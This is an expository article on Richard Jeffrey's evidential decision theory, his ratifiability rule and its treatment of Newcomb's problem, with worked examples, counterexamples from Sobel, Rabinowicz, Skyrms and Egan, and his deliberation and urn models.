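# Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability rule and his later view of Newcomb's problem

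## Jeffrey's decision theory and why Newcomb's problem troubled it

Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher of probability and rational choice who studied with Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel and spent most of his career at Princeton. His first book, *The Logic of Decision* (1965), gave a theory of how someone with given beliefs and desires ought to choose, now called evidential decision theory. In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which the theory seems to favour the wrong act. Jeffrey came to think so too, and he kept returning to the puzzle until his death. In 1983 he added a requirement of ratifiability, roughly that an act should still look best to an agent who has finally decided on it. In his last book he argued that Newcomb problems are not decision problems at all.

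### A theory without causes

Before Jeffrey, the leading decision theory was the one Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage distinguished acts, states and consequences. States are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and only states have probabilities. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and its value is the average utility of those consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states. This works only if the states do not depend on what the agent does, and Jeffrey noticed that people often describe their decisions using states that do depend on it.

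One of Jeffrey's examples was nuclear deterrence. Suppose a nation must either arm or disarm, knowing that its rival will do the same. War is worth −100 with nuclear weapons on both sides and −50 without them; peace is worth 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is 50 better whether there is war or peace, so it looks like the right choice. But someone who believes in deterrence thinks that arming lowers the probability of war from 0.8 to 0.1, and the comparison omits this effect, which is their main reason to arm.

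Jeffrey's remedy was to replace the probability of each state with its probability given the act. The desirability of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A & K)

where the sum runs over a list of states K, exactly one of which is actual. P(K | A) is the agent's probability for K given that she does A, and V(A & K) is the value to her of doing A when K holds. For the believer in deterrence, V(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, while V(disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Arming comes out ahead, as it should on those beliefs.

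A probability given an act makes sense only if acts can have probabilities. Jeffrey therefore treated both acts and states as propositions, in one collection that also contains their negations and combinations. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases. V also ranks many propositions that nobody can choose to make true. In *Decision*, a later draft chapter that he put on the web, Jeffrey points out that one can prefer sun to rain tomorrow while knowing that one has no say in the weather. V measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true, whether it concerns the weather or one's own next act.

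Hájek's *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey* explains that probabilities and desirabilities in the theory reflect what a person actually believes and prefers, whether or not she has good grounds for it. Joyce's biographical entry, *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, lists among the theory's main features that V(A) is the same for every choice of states K, so she need not begin by finding states that lie outside her influence. If her acts do influence the states, her conditional probabilities will already reflect it. The theory deliberately never uses the word "cause". According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey wanted to handle cases where states depend on acts without using causally loaded concepts.

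The rival measure, causal expected utility, differs by one term:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K)

Here the weights are the plain probabilities of the states, as they were for Savage, and the choice of states matters a great deal. War and peace are unsuitable because the nation has some influence over which occurs. The states must be something it cannot influence, such as whether its rival is of the kind that would start a war once both sides had disarmed. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, follows the philosopher David Lewis in taking the states to be "dependency hypotheses", propositions that capture all the relevant causal relationships between what the agent does and what she gets. Choosing suitable states already requires causal judgment, as Skyrms remarks, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without it.

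V and U are equal whenever P(K | A) equals P(K) for each of these states, that is, whenever doing A would give the agent no evidence about which state is actual. They can differ when A is evidence for a state that A does nothing to bring about.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, devised a case of this kind, and Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices, both hers and other people's, has already predicted what she will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. She knows all this. Let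 M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box.

| | M | not M |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, with Huttegger, that the predictor is good but fallible, so that P(M | one-boxing) = 0.9 and P(M | two-boxing) = 0.1, and suppose that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. Then

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

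V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

and one-boxing has much the higher desirability. For causal expected utility, M and its negation can serve as the states, because the contents of the box are beyond the agent's influence by the time she chooses. Write p for her plain probability of M:

U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

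Two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever the value of p. If an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, p is 0.5, and the expected values are 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If she is nearly sure that she will take one box, p is close to 0.9, and both expected values are higher but still differ by 1,000.

It is tempting to blame the conflict on the predictor's almost magical powers. The algebra does not bear this out. Subtracting one desirability from the other gives

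V(one-boxing) − V(two-boxing) = 1,000,000 × [P(M | one-boxing) − P(M | two-boxing)] − 1,000

If we call the difference in square brackets the gap, one-boxing has the higher desirability whenever the gap exceeds 0.001. A predictor that is right 50.1 per cent of the time, whichever act the agent performs, yields a gap of 0.002, and V is then 501,000 for one box and 500,000 for two. This is why Jeffrey called the predictor's high reliability a red herring. The threshold is the sure $1,000 divided by the possible $1,000,000, so it changes with the stakes. Jeffrey notes that for payoffs of 0, 1, 10 and 11, the gap would have to exceed one tenth.

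Because the threshold is so low, the problem can also arise in realistic cases. Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If Fisher had been right and smoking itself were harmless, quitting would still have been good news for a smoker because it would have been a sign of the better gene, though it would not have improved the smoker's health. Yet quitting would have the higher desirability if cancer were sufficiently more probable given smoking than given quitting, even for someone who enjoyed smoking and fully believed Fisher's hypothesis.

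### The case for two boxes and the case for one

The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality* describes how Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's expected utility and the principle of dominance. One act dominates another if it is better in every state, and two-boxing dominates one-boxing. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. The being has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want her to take both boxes whatever he saw, and she knows this without asking him. One-boxers tend to go home richer, but this should not sway her, because they were lucky in what they found in the box and each would have had another $1,000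 by taking both.

The case for taking one box rests on the agent's own beliefs. She thinks that about ninety in a hundred one-boxers find the million, and about ten in a hundred two-boxers. She has no reason to regard herself as an exception, because the being's record covers many people much like her, some of whom presumably considered the dominance argument and found it convincing. If she uses the unconditional probability of M, she judges both acts by a single number, although she believes that the right number for one-boxers is nine times the right number for two-boxers, and she will soon be one or the other. The friend behind the box can't help her, because he knows what is in it and she does not. Someone with only her information, who had to bet on her winnings after learning which act she had chosen, would bet on the million if she took one box and against it if she took both. Newcomb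 himself said that he would take only one box.

This reasoning looks hardest to resist when the being cannot err. If the gap is exactly 1, the outcomes of $1,001,000 and of nothing have probability zero, and the choice seems to be between $1,000 and $1,000,000. Jeffrey thought this version was a cheat because it requires the gap to stay at its maximum the whole time the agent is deciding, which he found very hard to accept as a real possibility.

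Both sides accept the table and the conditional probabilities, and both can agree that dominance is a bad guide in the deterrence case, but they disagree about why. An evidential decision theorist says it is because the probability of war differs from act to act. The probability of M does too, so the same reason applies to Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist says it is because arming helps to prevent war, a reason that doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem, since one-boxing does not help to put the million dollars in the box.

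In a variant of the story, the being waits until the agent has chosen, then fills the box or leaves it empty to match her choice, making a mistake one time in ten. One-boxing is now plainly right, because it usually causes the being to put the million in the box. But P(M | one-boxing) is still 0.9, P(M | two-boxing) is still 0.1, and the desirabilities are still 900,000 and 101,000. Any rule that uses only these conditional probabilities and payoffs, as Jeffrey's theory does, must give the same answer in both stories. Anyone who thinks the answers differ needs some further fact about the agent's beliefs to distinguish the stories, and the obvious candidate is her belief about what causes what.

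People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent chose two boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

### Where Jeffrey stood

In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel sorts the replies to such challenges. Some philosophers dismiss the problems as incoherent or irrelevant. Some defend taking one box. Others either argue that an ideal agent who properly applies a theory like Jeffrey's will take both boxes, or revise the theory slightly, hoping to keep what Sobel calls its "evidential, Humean spirit", after David Hume, who was sceptical about causal power. The most radical hold that only a causal theory gets every case right.

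For a long time Jeffrey, by his own account, accepted Newcomb problems as decision problems and two-boxing as their correct solution. Skyrms writes that examples of this sort convinced Jeffrey that the act most worth choosing is not always the one with the highest desirability. Jeffrey had nothing against the verdicts of the causal theories. He even had a favourite among them, Skyrms's 1980 version, which averages the desirability of an act over rival causal hypotheses, using their unconditional probabilities. But adopting it would have put causal notions into the foundations of decision theory, which Joyce says was anathema to him. So he tried to reach two-boxing from probabilities and desirabilities alone.

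His main publications on the matter, for which Jeffrey, in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives all the dates but the last, are these:

- 1965: *The Logic of Decision*, which ranks acts by desirability and appeared four years before Nozick's essay.
- 1981: "The Logic of Decision Defended", his defence of the theory in the journal *Synthese*.
- 1983: the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, with the ratifiability rule. By the corrected paperback of 1990 Jeffrey acknowledged that the rule breaks down in certain cases.
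- 1988 and 1993: papers on deliberation, among them "How to Probabilize a Newcomb Problem", in which he recast ratifiability in terms of how an agent's probabilities change as she makes up her mind.
- 2004: *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing*, a posthumous book that Jeffrey completed the day before he died, according to Stadler, in *Remembering Dick Jeffrey (1926*–*2002)*. In its final section, writes Fitelson (2005), in *Subjective Probability*, a review of the book, Jeffrey renounces much of what he had been saying about Newcomb's problem for many years.

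## The ratifiability rule and the cases that tell against it

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who decides to take one box learns something about herself that is also evidence about the million. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed that she take this evidence into account before she compares her options. She should suppose that she has finally decided on an option, work out what she would then believe, and check that no alternative would be better given those beliefs. An option that passes this test is ratifiable. Jeffrey also put the rule in a form he called romantic, which Sobel quotes: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

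### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey defined ratifiability informally, in a sentence that Skyrms reproduces. A ratifiable decision is a decision to perform an act that has the highest desirability by the probabilities the agent thinks she would have if she finally decided to perform it. To write this in symbols, let D(B) be the proposition that she finally decides on B. On that hypothesis, the desirability of an act A is

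V(A | D(B)) = Σ P(K | A & D(B)) · V(A & K)

and B is ratifiable if V(B | D(B)) is at least as great as V(A | D(B)) for every alternative A. The formula assumes that the outcome depends on what she does and not on what she had decided to do. Ratificationism is the doctrine that the acts worth choosing, given one's beliefs and desires, are the ratifiable ones. It adds one new element to Jeffrey's theory, a final decision that is distinct from the act and comes before it. Since this element is not a causal one, Sobel counts the rule as a fairly conservative revision.

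The rule requires a distinction between deciding and doing. To test one-boxing, the agent must ask how good it would be to take both boxes given that she has finally decided to take one. If deciding and doing were the same thing, that combination would have probability zero, the conditional probabilities in the formula would be undefined, and she could not make the comparison. Jeffrey therefore assumes that an agent might fail to carry out any final decision and perform any of the other acts instead, however unlikely that is. A prisoner who has decided to confess might have a stroke first, and one who has decided to keep silent might start confessing because someone has secretly given him sodium pentothal, the "truth drug". A change of mind does not count as a failure of this kind, because a decision the agent later changes was not final.

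Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen* ("On ratificationism"), doubts that slips can always take the form Jeffrey needs. Many accidents could prevent a person from carrying out a final decision to stay at home this evening, but it is much harder to think of one that would take her to the cinema without her having changed her mind.

### Newcomb's problem under the rule

How the rule applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what evidence a slip between decision and act would give about the million. Suppose that the being predicts by working out what the agent will decide, and that the accidents that might come between her decision and her act have nothing to do with the million. Her decision then screens off her act from M, so once the decision is known, the act gives no further evidence about the contents of the box. The probability of M is 0.9 given a final decision to take one box and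 0.1 given a final decision to take both, whichever act she performs.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Given a final decision for one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Given a final decision for two boxes | 100,000 | 101,000 |

The top right figure, for example, is 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent who had decided on it would rate taking both boxes 1,000 higher. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent who had decided on it would have no reason to prefer taking only one. Jeffrey thus gets the answer he wants from conditional probabilities and desirabilities, without mentioning causation.

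The result does not depend on the particular numbers. Whenever the decision screens off the act from the states, all the acts in a row share the same probabilities for the states, so an act that is better in every state has the highest value in that row. Rabinowicz notes that under this assumption the rule always favours a dominant act if there is one.

### Slips that carry evidence

Jeffrey's favourite example was a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each confess or keep silent, without communicating. If both confess, each serves four years, and if both keep silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is dominant. But if the prisoners are so alike that each takes his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, silence has a desirability of about −1 and confessing about −4, so Jeffrey's original theory favours silence. He thought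 this was bad advice, and the new rule corrects it as long as each prisoner regards his slips as irrelevant to what the other will do.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, suggested a variant in which the two prisoners' slips are correlated. Whatever would stop one prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too, and whatever would make one confess after he had decided to keep silent would probably make the other confess too. The table gives approximate values for both versions.

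| | Confessing | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips unrelated, decision to confess | −4 | −10 |
| Slips unrelated, decision to keep silent | 0 | −1 |
| Slips shared, decision to confess | −4 | −1 |
| Slips shared, decision to keep silent | −4 | −1 |

If the prisoners' slips in carrying out their decisions are unrelated, only confessing is ratifiable. If the slips are shared, a prisoner who has decided to confess would be glad to learn that something will stop him, because it would probably stop the other prisoner too. In that case, only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey remained sure that confessing was the right choice, and he called van Fraassen's version the more plausible of the two.

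The same change reverses the result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the being predicts what the agent will actually do, accidents included. The probability of M is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, whatever she has decided. In both rows of the Newcomb table, the values are now 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, so only one-boxing is ratifiable.

Even a much weaker link between slips and predictions is enough to make two-boxing unratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable only if, given a decision for two boxes, a slip into one-boxing would raise the probability of M by no more than 0.001. If the being foresees one slip in a hundred and otherwise bases its predictions on decisions, such a slip would raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.108. Two-boxing would then fail the test, with an expected value of 101,000 against 108,000 for one-boxing. The verdict on an agent's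 choice depends on what she believes about slips, even if she is practically certain that she will never slip.

Sobel thinks that van Fraassen's case turned Jeffrey against ratificationism before the second edition was printed. Jeffrey had still believed in the doctrine in 1981. In the preface to the 1983 edition, he promises the right solution in many of the troublesome cases, with the aside "(alas! not all)", which Sobel takes to be a last-minute insertion. If Sobel is right, Jeffrey already knew about the failure he acknowledged in the 1990 paperback when he published the rule. According to Rabinowicz, the 1983 text explicitly limits the rule to cases in which the decision does screen off the act. This limit keeps the rule from giving the wrong answer, but leaves it with no answer to the version of the dilemma that Jeffrey himself found more plausible.

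Sobel doubts that this case is more plausible. The prisoner is nearly certain to do what he decides, and the shared influence cannot work by changing his mind, so it has to be something like a stroke or a drug. It would be strange to expect a stroke to hit both prisoners or neither. The drug is less far-fetched than Sobel allows, since a jailer who drugged one prisoner to make him talk might well drug the other. But this would link only the cases in which a prisoner decides to stay silent and confesses anyway. Both options would then be ratifiable, and the rule would no longer exclude silence. Sobel does not rely much on plausibility, because a general rule of choice should also give the right answer in cases that are merely possible.

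A better defence of confessing is that, once the prisoner has finally decided to confess, the rule compares confessing with a silence he can no longer choose. He could stay silent only through an accident that he has no way of arranging. The accident would be good news about the other prisoner, but Jeffrey had come to think that good news of this kind should not guide a choice. If we leave it out and judge both acts by the probabilities the prisoner would have on deciding to confess, confessing is ratifiable again. Skyrms's formal definition of ratifiability has this effect, but applying it requires first identifying states that the agent cannot influence.

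### When the sensible act is not dominant

Prisoner's dilemmas and Newcomb's problem are easy cases for the rule because the act Jeffrey wants to recommend is dominant. Sobel's Popcorn Problem lacks this feature. A woman at the cinema would love some popcorn, but she is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out and has decided not to go and look. She also believes that the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to consciously notice, when and only when there is popcorn. Since she thinks she is highly suggestible, she is nearly sure that she will go to the lobby only if the signal prompts her to.

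Sobel ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, so suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. Suppose also that her probability for popcorn is 0.05, rising to 0.95 given that she goes. Then U is −9 for going and −0.25 for staying, whereas V is 9 for going and close to 0 for staying. Sobel thinks she should clearly stay in her seat, given how sure she is that there is no popcorn to buy. Staying is not dominant, however, because going would be better if there were popcorn.

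To apply the rule, we first suppose that she has finally decided to go. She would then be nearly sure that there was popcorn, and failing to carry out her decision would not change her mind, because she would be stopped by something like a stroke or a runaway truck, which has nothing to do with the vendor's stock. Going therefore looks better than staying, so it is ratifiable. Now we suppose instead that she has finally decided to stay. If she then found herself on the way to the lobby, the natural explanation would be that the signal had influenced her, and she would expect popcorn after all. Going again has the higher value, so staying is not ratifiable, which leaves going, the foolish option, as the only ratifiable one. Sobel considers this more damaging than van Fraassen's case because here the assumptions that produce the wrong answer are the natural ones.

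A defender of Jeffrey could object that a woman who knowingly walks to the lobby has changed her mind, so her decision to stay was never final. Sobel answers that people do some things intentionally without having decided to do them, and that the signal could make her go in this way. Even if he is right, the decision to stay does not screen off the act from the popcorn, so the case lies outside the limits Jeffrey set for his rule.

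Rabinowicz gives an example that falls within them. Two travellers, X and Y, want to meet, and each has come to a fork where he can go left, straight on or right. They will meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is a little more comfortable than the right. X's values are as follows, and Y's are the same with the roles reversed.

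| | Y goes left | Y goes straight on | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y are psychological twins who have faced such choices before. They have nearly always gone the same way, usually to the left, but have never agreed on what to do next time. X therefore thinks that Y will probably go left. He also thinks it more than 80 per cent likely that Y will take whichever road X decides on, and that if X failed to carry out his decision, the slip would tell him nothing more about Y.

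By causal expected utility, X should go right. If he gives a probability of 0.7 to Y's going left and divides the rest equally, U is 0.7 for right, 0.25 for left and −0.35 for straight on. But a decision to go right would be a sign that Y was going right too, and then left would be better. A decision to go left is unratifiable for the same kind of reason. Only a decision to go straight on is ratifiable, because given that decision, straight on is worth more than 0.3, left less than 0.3 and right less than 0.2. So under Jeffrey's rule X should go straight on, along the toll road, even though that option has the lowest causal expected utility.

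Rabinowicz sides with causal expected utility here, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument. If both travellers go right, they will miss the meeting, and both would do better by going straight on. But the ratifiability rule also leaves both prisoners worse off than if they had kept silent, and Jeffrey did not regard that as a defect. The more serious objection is that X, having decided to go right, would have good reason to expect a missed meeting. Rabinowicz replies that X now believes that Y will go left and that nothing X does can alter this. X now considers the belief he would form after deciding to go right justified but false, so he has no reason to be guided by it.

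X's present belief is based on Y's record of going left and the cautious habit behind it. Deciding to go right would give X strong additional evidence against it. The dispute is over whether he should choose using the beliefs he has before deciding or the better-informed ones he would have afterwards.

### No ratifiable option, or only a poor one

Some problems have no ratifiable option. In Skyrms's Mean Demon case, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and sets a penalty for that act. The agent loses 50 if she does the first act as predicted, 100 if she does the second as predicted, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Whichever act she decides on, the other then looks better.

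Jeffrey suspected that an agent in this position must have pathological beliefs or preferences. Rabinowicz finds the suspicion baffling, since nothing seems wrong with the agent except her circumstances. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already published a similar case, Death in Damascus, in 1978. In it, a man expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) describes a version in which one option is rational although it is not ratifiable.

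Skyrms says that an agent who sees that she has no ratifiable option may as well forget about ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility, despite the regret she foresees. If she thinks both predictions equally likely, the first act has an expected loss of 25 and the second of 50, so she should choose the first. Tossing a coin could give her a ratifiable option, but only if the toss itself loses her little utility and the demon cannot predict the result.

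Egan (2005) uses a similar instability to argue against the causal theory in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, published in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but not at the cost of his life, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. Since he now thinks he is probably not a psychopath, pressing has the higher causal expected utility, yet Egan thinks pressing is clearly irrational. Joyce (2012) says that in such cases, choosing an act gives evidence about its consequences that undermines the reason for choosing it.

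Egan considers a rule that would stop Paul from pressing: it forbids unratifiable options whenever a ratifiable one is available, and otherwise follows evidential decision theory. He rejects it because of a three-option case that *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on his paper, credits to Anil Gupta. In it, most cigar smokers have a condition that makes cigarettes better for them and abstinence very harmful. Most cigarette smokers would do better with cigars and badly if they abstained, while non-smokers do best by not smoking. Abstaining is the only ratifiable option, but it seems to be the one option that someone inclined towards cigars should avoid.

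The post defends the rule by arguing that only the ultimate decision is evidence of the condition, so anyone the rule persuades to abstain probably does not have the condition, and abstaining is best for her. Egan responded that a decision theory should also tell us when to criticise other people's choices, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker he should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed him.

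The rule is harder to defend in a case that *Back to ratificationism?* adapts from Skyrms. A nearly perfect predictor has prepared a black box and a white box. If she predicted that the agent would open the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she predicted that the agent would open the white box, she put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. The agent may also open neither box and receive one cent, and if she predicted this, she left both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option. Yet its desirability is only one cent, while that of opening the white box is about $1 and that of opening the black box about $2. For an agent who begins undecided, opening neither also has the lowest causal expected utility.

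The same essay suggests a repair. Deliberation directly produces a decision, and if decisions are the real options, states of indecision should count as options too. Being undecided between the boxes but leaning strongly towards the white one is then ratifiable and better than opening neither. The proposed rule is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility on the supposition that one chooses it. The essay leaves open what an agent should do if the predictor severely punishes indecision.

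This repair uses causal expected utility, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid, and it still needs the ratifiability test. As Skyrms points out, the causal expected utility of an act, on the supposition that one performs it, is V. Without the test, an agent who ranked ordinary acts this way would again take one box. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that a conditional form of the causal theory collapses into the evidential one.

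## Whether two-boxing can be reached without causal beliefs

Critics charged that Jeffrey's ratifiability rule, which he meant to be free of causal concepts, tacitly relies on concepts from causal decision theory. Skyrms makes the charge precise by formally defining ratifiability and asking what someone would have to know to apply it.

### Choosing the states

The definition uses the causal expected utility that an act B would have if the agent learned that she was going to do A:

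U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(B & K)

An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. Since U(A | A) equals V(A), the test compares the desirability of A with what the other acts would be worth in the circumstances that A indicates. Unlike Jeffrey's own test, it does not refer to final decisions or slips. In Newcomb's problem it gives the same figures as his test does when slips carry no evidence, and only two-boxing passes.

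However, the result depends on the choice of states. Suppose the states are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the agent does. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 if the prediction is correct and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, so U(two-boxing | one-boxing) is now only 101,000, against 900,000 for one-boxing. The figures are the same if the agent decides to two-box, so one-boxing passes the test and two-boxing fails it. These are the wrong states, because once the being has filled the box or left it empty, the agent's own act makes the prediction correct or wrong. But that is a judgment about what influences what, and the probabilities and payoffs in the problem do not supply it. Skyrms adds that even listing the acts takes causal judgment, since they have to be propositions that the agent can make true.

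With suitable states, ratifiability does what Jeffrey wanted. Skyrms proves that an act A has the highest causal expected utility, U, at the end of deliberation if the agent is then certain to do A, A was ratifiable throughout the last stretch, and the probabilities of the states given each act changed continuously. If some other act were better at the end, it would already have been better, given A, a moment earlier, and A would not have been ratifiable. But someone who has found the right states can calculate U directly. Skyrms concludes that it is simplest to maximise U and that ratifiability is interesting for other reasons.

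Some philosophers think the causal theory also needs a ratifiability test. Eells and William Harper described a case in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will take the third of three options.

| | Third option forecast | Third option not forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 5 | 1 |
| Second option | 2 | 3 |
| Third option | 4 | 2 |

Only the second option is ratifiable, and Eells and Harper thought it was the right choice. Causal expected utility (U) favours it only if the agent's probability that the predictor forecast the third option is below one third. Between one third and one half, U favours the third option, and above one half it favours the first. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the agent should simply follow U. If she learns something from watching herself deliberate, she should use it, but she can do so by recalculating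 U.

Jeffrey's original formula, which uses final decisions, avoids the problem of choosing states because V is the same whichever states one uses. He had difficulty explaining why the formula can be trusted when slips between decision and act carry no evidence, but not when they do. The natural explanation is that a prisoner's act never influences the other prisoner, and the formula happens to fit this fact only when slips carry no evidence. James Joyce holds that valid arguments from ratifiability presuppose causal decision theory, although he does not find Jeffrey's own worries about the doctrine compelling.

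Shin's *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (1991) formalises ratifiability, then derives the same structure more directly from beliefs about what would happen if things were otherwise. Under certain restrictions on beliefs, Bayesian and causal decision theory then coincide. Gibbard and Harper had built their causal theory from much the same kind of beliefs, so this result helps Jeffrey less than it seems to.

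Ratifiability is also used in game theory. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that players who have common knowledge of their rationality will be in a correlated equilibrium. Skyrms points out that this argument depends on ratifiability, since a player who privately learned which act she would perform would have no incentive to switch.

### Knowing one's own mind

An evidential decision theorist can also reach two-boxing by keeping the rule of maximising V and arguing that careful thought removes the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. If the gap falls to zero, V is 1,000 higher for two-boxing, and the theorist doesn't need a ratifiability test.

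Ellery Eells developed this argument in the early 1980s. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box, and never otherwise. Once she knows whether she has the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. Such tickles are rare, but Eells thought that a rational agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge, called the metatickle, has the same effect.

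Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning formally. Take Fisher's hypothesis about smoking, and let C be the proposition that the agent has the gene, A that she smokes, and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. Eells assumes that the gene can make a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which smoking is the best choice. Once we know T, the gene therefore makes no further difference to whether she smokes:

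P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C)

If she is certain of T, the condition on T can be dropped, and A is independent of C. Independence is symmetric, so smoking is no evidence that she has the gene, and hence no evidence that she will get cancer. V and U therefore agree. In Newcomb's problem, the gene's counterpart is whatever in the agent's make-up allows the being to predict her.

This argument still relies on causal beliefs. Eells requires the agent to believe its main assumption, which is about how a common cause produces an act. Jeffrey could perhaps accept that, since he objected to causal notions in the foundations of decision theory, not to agents having causal beliefs. His own version, from 1981, does not mention common causes. In it, the agent acts on the probabilities she has at the end of deliberation, when she already knows more or less what she will do. Jeffrey wrote that a prisoner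 who knows his own decision knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will once he has acted.

Self-knowledge of this kind covers the agent's choice but not whether she then slips and performs a different act. Armendt shows that Eells needs a further premise, roughly that slips are as likely to go one way as the other whichever state is actual, and van Fraassen's case violates it. Eells and Elliott Sober answered that if an agent thinks her slips will bring her act into line with the state whatever she decides, standards of rational choice hardly apply to her. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case, in which only one act can result. But slips can be linked to the state even when the agent's choice still strongly influences what she does. The evidential theory ought to be able to handle such a case, and it gets it wrong.

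The argument also works only if the right act is dominant. Sobel points out that in the Popcorn Problem, an agent who keeps recalculating V becomes more and more convinced that she will go to the lobby and that there is popcorn there, so removing the correlation at the end comes too late.

### An urn for the agent and the being

Jeffrey's urn model, which dates back to his 1988 paper, shows how the gap might shrink. The version in *Decision* treats the agent's choice and the being's prediction as independent draws from the same urn. Each ticket is marked "1" for one box or "2" for two, and nobody knows the proportion x marked "2". If the agent knew x, her draw would give her no evidence about the being's. Since she doesn't, her draw is evidence about x and therefore about the prediction.

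At first she regards all values of x as equally likely. As she deliberates, her probability piles up towards one end of the scale. If it moves towards two-boxing, its density is (t + 1)x^t, where t starts at zero and grows, and integrating gives

P(two-boxing) = (t + 1)/(t + 2)

P(M | one-boxing) = 2/(t + 3)

P(M | two-boxing) = 1/(t + 3)

(The t + 3 in the denominator of the first formula in Jeffrey's note is a slip.) The gap is 1/(t + 3). It starts at one third, when V is about 667,000 for one-boxing and 334,000 for two-boxing. At t = 997 the gap is 0.001 and V is 2,000 for both acts. After that, two-boxing has the higher V. Jeffrey remarks that if t counts thousandths of a minute, the agent prefers two boxes after a minute's deliberation.

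The model does not specify what moves her in that direction. It cannot be V, which is higher for one-boxing until t reaches 997. V is higher for two-boxing only after that point, and by then she is already 99.9 per cent sure that she will take both boxes.

The gap does not have to shrink, either. In the version Jeffrey thought was a cheat, the agent is certain that all the tickets are alike and is unsure only whether they are 1s or 2s. The two draws must then match, so the gap is 1. She can become more confident that the tickets are 1s or that they are 2s, but as long as she has any doubt left, V remains 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore preferable up to the moment of decision.

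### Getting stuck

Skyrms had raised a more general difficulty in 1982, which Huttegger reconstructs. Suppose an agent's probability of doing an act rises whenever that act has the higher V, and suppose, as Eells and Jeffrey thought, that the gap shrinks towards zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever act it is. While she is undecided, the gap is large and one-boxing has the higher V, so she moves towards taking one box. This narrows the gap until the two acts have the same V, and she stops.

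In Jeffrey's urn, this happens when she is 99.9 per cent sure of one-boxing. (The density is then the mirror image of the one above, and the gap is again 1/(t + 3).) If she became any surer, two-boxing would have the higher V and she would move back. If she became less sure, one-boxing would have the higher V and she would move forward again. She can reach two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.9 per cent sure of two-boxing. An agent who starts undecided ends up almost, but never completely, certain that she will take one box.

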